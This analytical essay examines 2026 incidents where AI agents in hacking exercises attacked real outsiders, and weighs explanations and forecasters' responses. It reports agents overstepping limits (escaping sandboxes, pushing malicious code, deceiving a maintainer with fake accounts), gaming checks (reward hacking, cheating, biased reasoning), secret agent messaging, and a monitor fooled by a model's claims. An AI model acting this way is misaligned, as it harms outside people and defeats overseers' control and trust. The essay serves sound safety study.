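Mythos 5 was the worst model, but others misbehaved too. In the replay of the British incident, six of the seven models tested often continued the attack even though they answered, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

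Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a stated target. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
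| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column makes the low scores less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attacked an outsider, mostly because it predicted that an attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attack.

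Anthropic's three newest models in this table look much better, and the company's own replays also suggest an improvement. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of them, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The British figures of 1 percent or less are far below that 30 percent, which shows how much these rates depend on the exercise.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic suspects improved training, citing its finding that adding more alignment exercises to a model's RL made its reasoning less biased on a separate test. UK AISI points out that the newer models are much better at recognizing an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of its exercises. The improvement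 may be real, but if a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, its behavior doesn't show how it would treat an actual maintainer.

Test awareness can also inflate a model's measured rate of misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Its 32 percent rate may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main conclusions about the original incident.

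They do not accept "it thought it was in a simulation" as a general reason to disregard bad behavior. OpenAI has found models writing that they are in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where they are doing real work. The worry in 2025 was that a model might treat a test as a story and misbehave in it, but by 2026 models were treating the real world as a story and attacking real people.

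### Open doors and missing filters

In another group of explanations, the testers are at fault. Anthropic's model reached the internet because of a mistake, and UK AISI's did because of a decision that the institute says it should have reconsidered as models became more capable. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had described the Hugging Face attack as more of a "containment story" than an attacker story. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure, that the security basics of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

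That is a good explanation of how the agents reached outsiders and what companies should fix first. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated. But poor isolation doesn't explain why an agent that can reach outsiders attacks them. The two cases also differ from OpenAI's, in which the models used an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment.

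Faulty tasks explain a little more of the misbehavior. UK AISI says that in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it adds that agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Both organizations had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in public products. Willison said UK AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the first three of the company's incidents.

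That is reassuring for customers, but less so as evidence about alignment, because a filter checks a model's conduct from outside and doesn't show what the model will try to do. Belrose and Pope's argument was about training, so they can't use the missing filters to excuse the failures.

The Claude models in Anthropic's first three incidents had received their normal safety training, so Shlegeris's doubt about whether some of OpenAI's models had received any doesn't apply to them.

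Even outside checks can fail if they rely on a model's own account. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews transcripts afterward for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

### Explanations from training

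The economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly pushes models toward imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. He says this produces "distorted intelligence", which shows up as cheating, false confidence, flattery and hacking. He quotes the reasoning of a Hugging Face attacker, which acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

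Acemoglu also suspects that training one large model on one specialized task after another distorts its behavior in ways nobody can foresee. He would prefer simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to a defined field such as legal work. He admits that models are too opaque for anyone to be sure he is right.

His diagnosis fits the evidence on reward hacking and connects the sycophancy of 2025 with the break-ins of 2026, but it doesn't make either of them minor. Acemoglu compares today's models to cars with impressive engines and faulty brakes, and he thinks nobody should rely on them yet. He sounds like an optimist about the remedy, because he sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. This claim is conditional, like Pope's advice about rewards, and the break-ins can't refute it because companies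 haven't met the condition.

A more specific explanation is that training rewards violations that nobody detects. This adds detection to the arithmetic for broken tasks, where *p* and *q* are the chances that an honest and a forbidden attempt succeed. If graders catch a share *d* of forbidden attempts and impose a penalty *c*, training favors the forbidden route when

*q* − *d* × *c* > *p*

In an invented example where *p* is 2 percent, *q* is 20 percent and the penalty equals the reward, breaking the rules earns more reward on average than following them if graders catch fewer than 18 percent of the violations. Training can also favor any habit of reasoning that makes violations harder to spot.

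Järviniemi and colleagues propose something close to this for Mythos 5. They suspect that training favored reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, whatever the evidence, because acting on those conclusions got tasks done. They list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favoring the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated his use of AI coding tools as a sign that he was a decoy, although many real programmers use them. Mythos 5 used these bad arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

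The one-sidedness is good evidence that something other than accuracy was shaping the model's reasoning, but weak evidence about where the habit came from. The British researchers had no access to Anthropic's training data. Anthropic looked and found some biased reasoning in its RL transcripts, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the tasks weren't directly rewarding it. The company could not identify a single root cause.

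These explanations can all be true at once, although people sometimes argue publicly as if they were rivals. A model may acquire a bad habit in training, meet an impossible task that brings it out, and do damage because someone left it connected to the internet. Fixing any one of these would have helped, but only the first concerns alignment, so an explanation that mentions only the other two leaves alignment out.

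### Is "rogue" a misleading word?

Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* similarly argues that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but testers can easily set them up to attack.

The word suggests a machine that has dropped its task to pursue its own purpose. Anthropic found no sign of that in its four cases, where the models kept working on the exercises they were given. UK AISI also says its agents acted to complete their task, and that deception was a by-product.

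Still, avoiding the word doesn't make the conduct less serious. An agent that invents people to deceive a volunteer is misaligned if neither its developer nor its user wanted that, whatever its goal. Moody himself conceded, after describing how the Hugging Face agents pressed one another to make sacrifices, that it is hard to see what other words would fit.

Anthropic's language was inconsistent. In 2025 it described fictional blackmail as deliberate and strategic, but in July 2026 it described attacks on real companies mostly in terms of false beliefs and faulty equipment. The company may have had good reasons for each description, but a reader of both could easily conclude that the staged cases were more worrying.

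### Who called the break-ins bugs?

McKerchar and Willison both treated the incidents mainly as failures of containment, and Haldar had earlier called the Hugging Face attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. Their reasons are sensible, but they concern security, and none of the three was revising an earlier forecast that alignment would be easy. Acemoglu does discuss alignment, but he considers the models defective, so he isn't dismissing the incidents.

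Belrose and Pope argued in their essay that AI agents were unlikely to escape unprompted, and the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence against that forecast than against any other. But to show that either of them has moved the goalposts, critics still need a later statement in which one of them dismisses the attack.

Anthropic's July report is the closest thing to an official version of the product-bug reading. The company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and gave three reasons: it had told the models they had no internet access, the models had reached the internet through an open path without breaking out, and the newest model had stopped when it realized its target was real.

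The report disclosed that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that the company was real, said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what Anthropic wanted, and warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. But it treated the models' written statements about the simulation as evidence of what they believed. It also cited the newest model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later replayed that run, the model continued its attack most of the time, so the original decision may have been luck.

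The company then changed its position publicly. In August, after the British disclosure, it told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. TechSpot reported that the company had admitted its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September it named two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that in October the company called Mythos 5's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty".

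None of this amounted to moving the goalposts. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in reports on its earlier models, and its July account did not rely on a promise that alignment would be easy. The company gave an explanation that was too favorable, then tested it and published the results that undermined it.

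## Who has conceded, who has held firm, and who has grown more optimistic?

The optimists with the clearest public records became more optimistic in the winter of 2025–26, when fixes for the failures of spring 2025 seemed to be working. The largest break-ins came months later. Since then, the frankest admissions have come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few optimists have made public statements both before and after July 2026.

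### Garriga-Alonso's forecast

Garriga-Alonso published *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* on 25 November 2025. Two days later he published *Concrete reasons why alignment is on track to be solved*, a reply to Hubinger's more worried essay. He argued that the good behavior of RL-trained models contradicted the theory that heavy training on imperfect measures gives an AI values that people don't share.

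Garriga-Alonso went through the known cases of misbehavior and found most of them unconvincing. In one test, a model playing a stock trader receives a tip about a secret merger. One colleague warns about insider trading, another says that everyone is counting on the model, and the model buys the shares. He thought the model had reasonably inferred what its bosses wanted. He also cited a finding that instructions strongly discouraging such behavior reduced it to nearly zero.

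The replay of the British incident partly supports him, because an explicit prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks. But a model that attacks strangers unless someone forbids it isn't following its developers' intent very well. Claude Opus 4.5, released the day before his essay, also often cheated on impossible tasks even when told not to.

His evidence on lying was stronger, and he reacted to it by writing, "Surely it can't be this easy?!" Cundy and Gleave had trained detectors to recognize lies from a model's internal activity, then used those detectors to score the model during RL. Lying fell from 25 to 5 percent, and the detectors kept working throughout, although nobody updated them as the model changed.

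He said reward hacking from RL was "way less than I would have expected" and that every release seemed to reduce it. He gave no figure for his earlier expectation, so nobody can check the comparison. The trend has been uneven. When told not to cheat on impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated about as often as Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview roughly half as often.

He also expected that companies were by then using their models to catch cheating in training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did have automated reviews, but by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to its tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. In some cases, the automated monitors had flagged a faulty task but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning.

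His claim that data center security was not "actually a problem" has held up less well. He thought a company could use safer software and isolate everything. He was discussing people who misuse AI, rather than AI that escapes, but the claim was about how hard it is to secure a computer system. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested its isolated environment, but its agents still got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use.

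Garriga-Alonso's central claim, that nobody had seen a model scheme to take over the world, has held up better. Fortune (September 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July attack, described the agents as seeking a score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. He can fairly cite that, but it doesn't save his broader thesis that models were learning to do what developers intend.

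He believed his forecast enough to act on it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from spring 2026, reports that he quit his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He still thought current methods would be enough. At some point he also edited the post, calling a footnote that defended insider trading "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". That is a partial concession, and he didn't say which parts of the post he meant. Without a statement from him about the July attack, accusers can say that parts of his forecast did badly, but not that he explained the failure away.

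### Leike and the fixes that worked

Leike, of Anthropic, has been optimistic since at least 2022. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from early 2026, he wrote that he had become "pretty nervous" in 2025. Nobody knew whether developers could keep models aligned while greatly increasing RL, and the early results were bad. Besides the failures of Claude 3.7 and o3, early versions of Opus 4 set a record for deception. He wrote his colleagues a memo about his worries, but later decided that it "didn't age well".

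He changed his mind because the next models were better. Anthropic measures this mostly by automated auditing, which works in three steps:

1. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web.
2. The auditor tries to get the model under test to misbehave.
3. A separate model judges the resulting transcript.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5.

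Leike was most impressed by how little work the improvement took. The fix for the blackmail and sabotage seen in the staged tests of 2025 consisted of some example answers, some RL prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, the failure rate on those tests was close to zero.

Leike considered whether the models had simply learned to recognize tests. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 more suspicious of being tested. The model then became both less suspicious and less misaligned. If suspicion were producing the good behavior, reducing it would be expected to make the model more misaligned. Leike concluded that test recognition had some effect but explained little of the progress.

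These results are better evidence than a general impression that models seem nice. But automated auditing can miss serious problems. When Anthropic later trained Hacker-Opus on hackable tasks, the model's automated alignment score improved slightly, even though it would attack outside companies to satisfy a grader. Simple interventions can also go wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training, partly because the model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats.

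The break-ins are a bigger problem for Leike's argument. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 came after the models that had stopped blackmailing fictional executives, yet both attacked real outsiders during hacking exercises. The fixes worked in the situations Anthropic had studied but did not prevent this different kind of misconduct.

Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce. Once models do things people can't follow, he wrote, researchers will be trying to improve a score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust. He called this an unsolved problem. His team had spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise models on tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress.

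He hopes to avoid solving the hardest version of the problem directly. Developers would build a model about as good at alignment research as people are, check that it is trustworthy while they can still understand its work, and then have it figure out how to align more capable systems. One reader objected that human science corrects itself because researchers make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model might make the same subtle mistake and approve one another's work. Better performance on easily scored research tasks wouldn't remove that danger.

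The July attack doesn't contradict Leike's caveat, because Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents failed while people could still read their reasoning. The attack is more troubling than a contradiction would be, because problems were still appearing in these easier conditions. Anthropic's later reports give the company's position, so they don't show how far Leike himself has changed his mind.

### When a successful fix is good news

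Becoming more optimistic after a failure can be rational, provided that the optimist counts the failure as well as the fix. The earlier example began with odds of 4 to 1 that alignment is easy, and one failure reduced them to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. Suppose that developers then try a simple fix and it works. If that has a probability of 0.9 when alignment is easy and 0.6 when it is hard, the new odds are

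4/3 × 0.9/0.6 = 2/1

The optimist is now 67 percent confident, which is higher than just after the failure but lower than before it. Someone who ignores the failure and counts only the fix gets

4/1 × 0.9/0.6 = 6/1

That is 86 percent. After another failure and fix, the same reasoning raises it to 90 percent, while counting everything gives 50. Optimism about fixes becomes an excuse when someone reasons this way, because they grow more confident every time a model misbehaves, as long as somebody patches it afterwards.

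An honest optimist can still end up more confident than before if the fix raised the odds that alignment is easy by more than the failure lowered them. If the failure divided those odds by three, the fix would have to multiply them by more than three. Leike's account could meet this condition. He already thought that more RL might make models deceptive, so he may have expected some bad results whether alignment was easy or hard, and the speed of the recovery may have changed his view more than the failures did. But his memo was internal, so outsiders can't check how worried he was.

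The same fixes may barely change pessimists' views. One participant in a discussion on genericmodel's page said that RLHF's continued success was only a small positive update, because it had been "priced in" three years earlier. Someone who always expected alignment methods to work until models became much more capable can stay worried without being stubborn.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected. By Bayes' rule, a drop from 40 to 8 percent requires evidence about 8 times more likely if AI won't cause extinction than if it will, and a drop from 50 to 5 percent requires evidence 19 times more likely.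 Good behavior by models that couldn't take over anyway seems too weak to justify that by itself, though Dalrymple also hoped that weaker, trusted models could be used to supervise stronger ones.

Garriga-Alonso gave another reason for optimism, that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK" because new models improve only gradually. The break-ins fit this argument, since companies survived and learned from them, but any failure short of a catastrophe would fit it too. To keep the argument from becoming an excuse, he would have to name a survivable failure that would change his mind, such as a type of misconduct that keeps coming back after developers try to remove it.

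### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026 and said why, although neither stopped developing AI.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL tasks | About a month from April, before it knew of any break-ins |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks after the July disclosures; some remained paused on 31 August |
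| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, by outsiders and briefly by its own staff | Resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 26 August |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would use the delay on the largest run to gather more evidence of alignment, and that it now required stronger evidence throughout training. It estimated that the company's expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI gave up time and computing power, which makes the pauses more convincing than an apology would be.

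OpenAI's new safeguards don't amount to a clear admission about alignment. The company also feared that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July attack, was dangerously good at hacking. Fortune (August 2026) notes that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pause at that point. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", even though its announcement listed the attack first among its reasons for concern.

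Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded. Alexander relays reports that Altman called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander was glad, but also puzzled, because he thought Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like it. According to *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026), Altman said in August that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment".

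In its full account of the attack, published on 26 August, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and named four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their secret message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely. That fits 1a3orn's explanation that training gives agents too few reasons to give up.

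The account also includes facts that make the attack look more like a lapse. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both facts matter for customers' safety, and OpenAI did not use them to deny the misalignment, which it reported alongside them. But some staff had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and the people handling a related security incident in July did not know what it meant. Better monitoring would not have helped much if warnings failed to reach the right people.

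Anthropic came closer to an embarrassing reversal. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused risky RL for several weeks after the July incidents (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The pause was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic made its argument.

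The disclosure corrected the public record, but it was still fair of critics to ask why Anthropic had contrasted itself with OpenAI in the meantime.

### Pachocki on the limits of current methods

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the most searching statement by a senior figure at either company, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default".

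He separated two aims that optimists often combine. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish its task. Value alignment means that it holds principles and applies them sensibly when instructions are unclear, when someone tries to manipulate it, or when it believes nobody is watching. An agent that attacks a stranger's server to finish an exercise may have plenty of goal alignment but too little value alignment. Much of Garriga-Alonso's evidence was about whether models do what developers ask, which doesn't settle how they behave when nobody has told them what is off limits.

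Pachocki then explained why the two main methods for teaching values can fail. Developers can reward good conduct during RL, but the lesson may not extend to situations the training didn't cover. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents mostly followed a rule against manipulating people, yet they broke into systems, which violated the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Pachocki's wording suggests that the models had received at least some training in values, which weakens Shlegeris's guess that some of them had received none, though it doesn't show which models were trained this way or how much.

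Alternatively, developers can build on the decent characters a model has absorbed from human writing. This is close to the optimists' claim that models learn good values from text. Pachocki objected that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to distort its decent-seeming thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thought this had probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model. The description fits Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to believe that real targets were simulated.

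He was also losing confidence in OpenAI's main way of checking its work, reading a model's written reasoning. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. This undermines Garriga-Alonso's argument that models would show their scheming because they aren't smart enough to hide it.

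Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The British exercises neither confirm nor refute this, because Astra had usually identified the results it was shown as fabricated. Pachocki still concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

It would be wrong to call him a converted optimist. By his own account, he was already wondering in 2023 how to alert people to what was coming. He also still wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and use it on the alignment problem, much as Leike does. The two men differ mostly in how much time they think this plan needs.

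Other insiders sounded more alarmed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Hubinger then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger was already very worried about future models in 2025, so his estimate is consistent with his earlier view.

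Outside the companies, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, kept that label in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They offered what they called a middle ground between security experts and AI safety researchers, many of whom saw a crisis for alignment. But they did not treat the break-ins as trivial, calling them loss-of-control incidents and writing more than 13,000 words about them.

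### The responses, sorted

The record includes people who conceded openly, narrowed their claim, kept it but offered a new explanation, or became more optimistic because fixes worked. Some did more than one of these.

| Who | When | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | December 2025 | Withdrew one argument and called reward optimization likelier than he had thought, but kept his main claim | Open concession on part of the claim |
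| 1a3orn | 2026 | Blamed faulty training tasks, and granted that addict-like behavior is evidence against easy steering | New explanation, with a concession |
| Vie | November 2025 | Called alignment more solvable because developers could keep cheating from leading to malice | Greater optimism |
| Garriga-Alonso | November 2025 to spring 2026 | Said reward hacking was rarer than he expected; later called part of his essay naive | Greater optimism, then half a concession |
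| Dalrymple | January 2026 | Cut his extinction estimate sharply | Greater optimism |
| Leike | Early 2026 | Said simple fixes had worked, but only on models that people can still understand | Greater optimism, with a stated limit |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | Blamed operations, then named two alignment problems | New explanation, then open concession |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Admitted misalignment and also described missing safeguards | Open admission |

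Narrowed claims are hard to identify, because an accuser has to find a broader claim that the same person made earlier. Todd's critics haven't produced one. Leike limited his claim to models that people can understand, but that isn't a retreat either, because he stated the limit before the break-ins.

Every clear case of greater optimism in the table comes from before July 2026. Those people could rationally have become more hopeful on the evidence they had. By the same reasoning, they should have become less hopeful after the attacks, unless they have a reason to think the attacks were just as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Someone would be moving the goalposts if they counted the disappearance of blackmail in staged tests as good news but now say that attacks on real companies are uninformative because they happened during tests.

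Belrose and Pope don't appear in the table. Critics who made accusations over the July attack directed them at other people or at nobody in particular, and didn't quote a response from either of them. Even if they have said nothing, their silence would not be a concession or an excuse. Belrose refused in 2023 to limit their arguments to chatbots, and critics can still hold Belrose to that. Pope wrote that finding himself wrong should make him think alignment is harder, so the question for him is how much harder he now thinks it is.

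## Do the accusers hold their own predictions to the same standard?

The accusers do not always hold their own predictions to the same standard. Yudkowsky and Soares count chatbots' failures as evidence for their theory but give little weight to chatbots' good behavior. However, their distinction between understanding human values and caring about them appears in their earlier writing, so they did not invent it to explain ChatGPT away. Hubinger weighs the evidence more fairly, and on his view most of the failures in this dispute are weak evidence for either side.

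### The counter-charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no result could contradict. The three wrote for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. But the passages they quote show a double standard. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six kinds of failure, including Claude 3.7's cheating and ChatGPT's flattery, and says they look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could use the same reasoning to suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone.

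It can be fair to give a failure more weight than a success. Suppose a model fails a certain test 5 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 20 percent of the time if it is hard. One failure multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 4. One pass multiplies the odds that it is easy by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. But eight independent passes multiply those odds by about 4, which cancels the failure. Anyone who counts the failures therefore also has to count the many times nothing went wrong.

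Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to discount a model's friendly talk, because a misaligned model with the same training would talk that way too. That reason doesn't apply to good conduct in situations the training never covered.

The theory that Barnett and colleagues prefer is also hard to refute. They say all six behaviors are human, not alien, and point out that Hitler, whom the chatbot Grok had imitated, was a person. But people have done nearly everything an AI might do, so a theory of "human drives" rules out little. They also say that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, people should be catching AIs that plot to kill everyone. That misreads the theory, which is about what AIs will do once they are more powerful than people. It is so hard to test because it is consistent with weak models that don't plot.

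They acknowledge that sycophancy and reward hacking are "certainly concerning". Their evidence for optimism is that models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. By the standard they apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, they should count the following summer's break-ins against that trend.

In another exchange, a defender of the pessimists argued that if a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI to become steadily more capable, and disagree only about the final outcome, then neither can be refuted before that outcome arrives. A critic answered that some theories are vaguer than others: "the sky is green" and "the sky is not green" can each be wrong, but "the sky may or may not be green" can't. Both had a point. Pessimists took a real risk of being wrong when they disagreed with people who thought powerful AI was impossible,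 but they have taken fewer such risks against optimists who also expected it.

### Understanding values and caring about them

Matthew Barnett had made a more careful argument two years earlier, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger, and began with two MIRI parables. In Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a wish-granting device throws her out. In a 2017 talk by Soares, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

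Barnett separated two problems:

1. Specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. Getting an AI to care about maximizing that function.

He argued that MIRI had called both of them hard, and that GPT-4 was on its way to solving the first. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a sensible answer. He concluded only that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about its answers, or that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand people.

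Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's goals. Bensinger asked what GPT-4 had added, since an AI could already ask a person whether an outcome was good. One commenter answered that a person is slow and lacks context, while developers could build a language model into the AI's thinking. Building it in is a real advantage, but it doesn't make the AI act on the language model's advice.

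Much of the argument was about old quotations, and they vary in quality.

| Quotation or example | Who relied on it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2016: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task" | Barnett | Little. The passage is about connecting an AI's picture of a person to the AI's goals |
| Soares, same paper: a machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" | Bensinger | MIRI separated understanding from caring long before GPT-4 |
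| Yudkowsky, 2016: an AI built to produce smiles works out that its programmers would object to its plan, and hides it | Both | Mostly MIRI, because this AI understands people well. But the programmers had also specified the wrong goal |
| Soares, 2017: the broom's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about" | Barnett | MIRI treated specification as a problem in its own right |
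| Yudkowsky, 2010: praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" | Barnett | He expected AI to master language much later than it did |

MIRI is not guilty of the main charge, because the quotations show that its researchers drew the distinction before the evidence came in, which is one of the four tests for goalpost-moving. But Barnett was right that they had also presented specification as a serious difficulty, and that fluent AI arrived earlier than they expected. He quotes Bensinger conceding that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such language ability so early. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he was somewhat frustrated that Yudkowsky had not really acknowledged how different the world looked from the picture in his writing.

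In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the parable about the burning building, saying that it was about the complexity of human values, not about an AI. One reviewer of Barnett's essay found this implausible. Yudkowsky did at least date and sign the note, and in it he grants that the complexity matters for what an AI would have to want.

A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his point. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong feared an AI that would follow a flawed goal to the letter, but language models usually do what the user meant. MIRI's distinction doesn't answer his restated claim, which is about what models do and not just what they understand. The claim described chatbots fairly, but it fits the agents of 2026 less well. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package was surely not the intended solution, and then published it. It could state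 the intention but did not act on it, much as Soares had warned in 2016.

### Who predicted the failures?

Reward hacking was publicly known in 2016. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the goal to be finishing the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

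DeepMind (2020) later used the same boat to explain how the fault arises. Developers often give an agent small rewards along the way so that it learns faster. These are safe if they are "potential-based". In the simplest case, each position on the course has a fixed value and the agent earns the change in value as it moves:

reward for a move = value of new position − value of old position

If the reward depends only on the boat's net change in position, a boat that returns to its starting point earns nothing, however many times it circles. CoastRunners instead rewarded each target hit, so circling scored higher than finishing the race.

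This explanation doesn't depend on a theory about alien minds. As OpenAI explained, developers often can't capture exactly what they want, so they use imperfect measures that are easy to score. Optimists accept this too, and it follows from Pope's advice about rewards and from Belrose and Pope's account of gradient descent. Lakatos held that a programme earns no credit for predicting what its rivals also predict. By that rule, pessimists can't claim reward hacking as support for their theory.

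Clark and Amodei also proposed remedies, including human feedback. They thought a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling, but warned that such methods could have their own shortcomings. Less than nine years later, thumbs-up ratings from users helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

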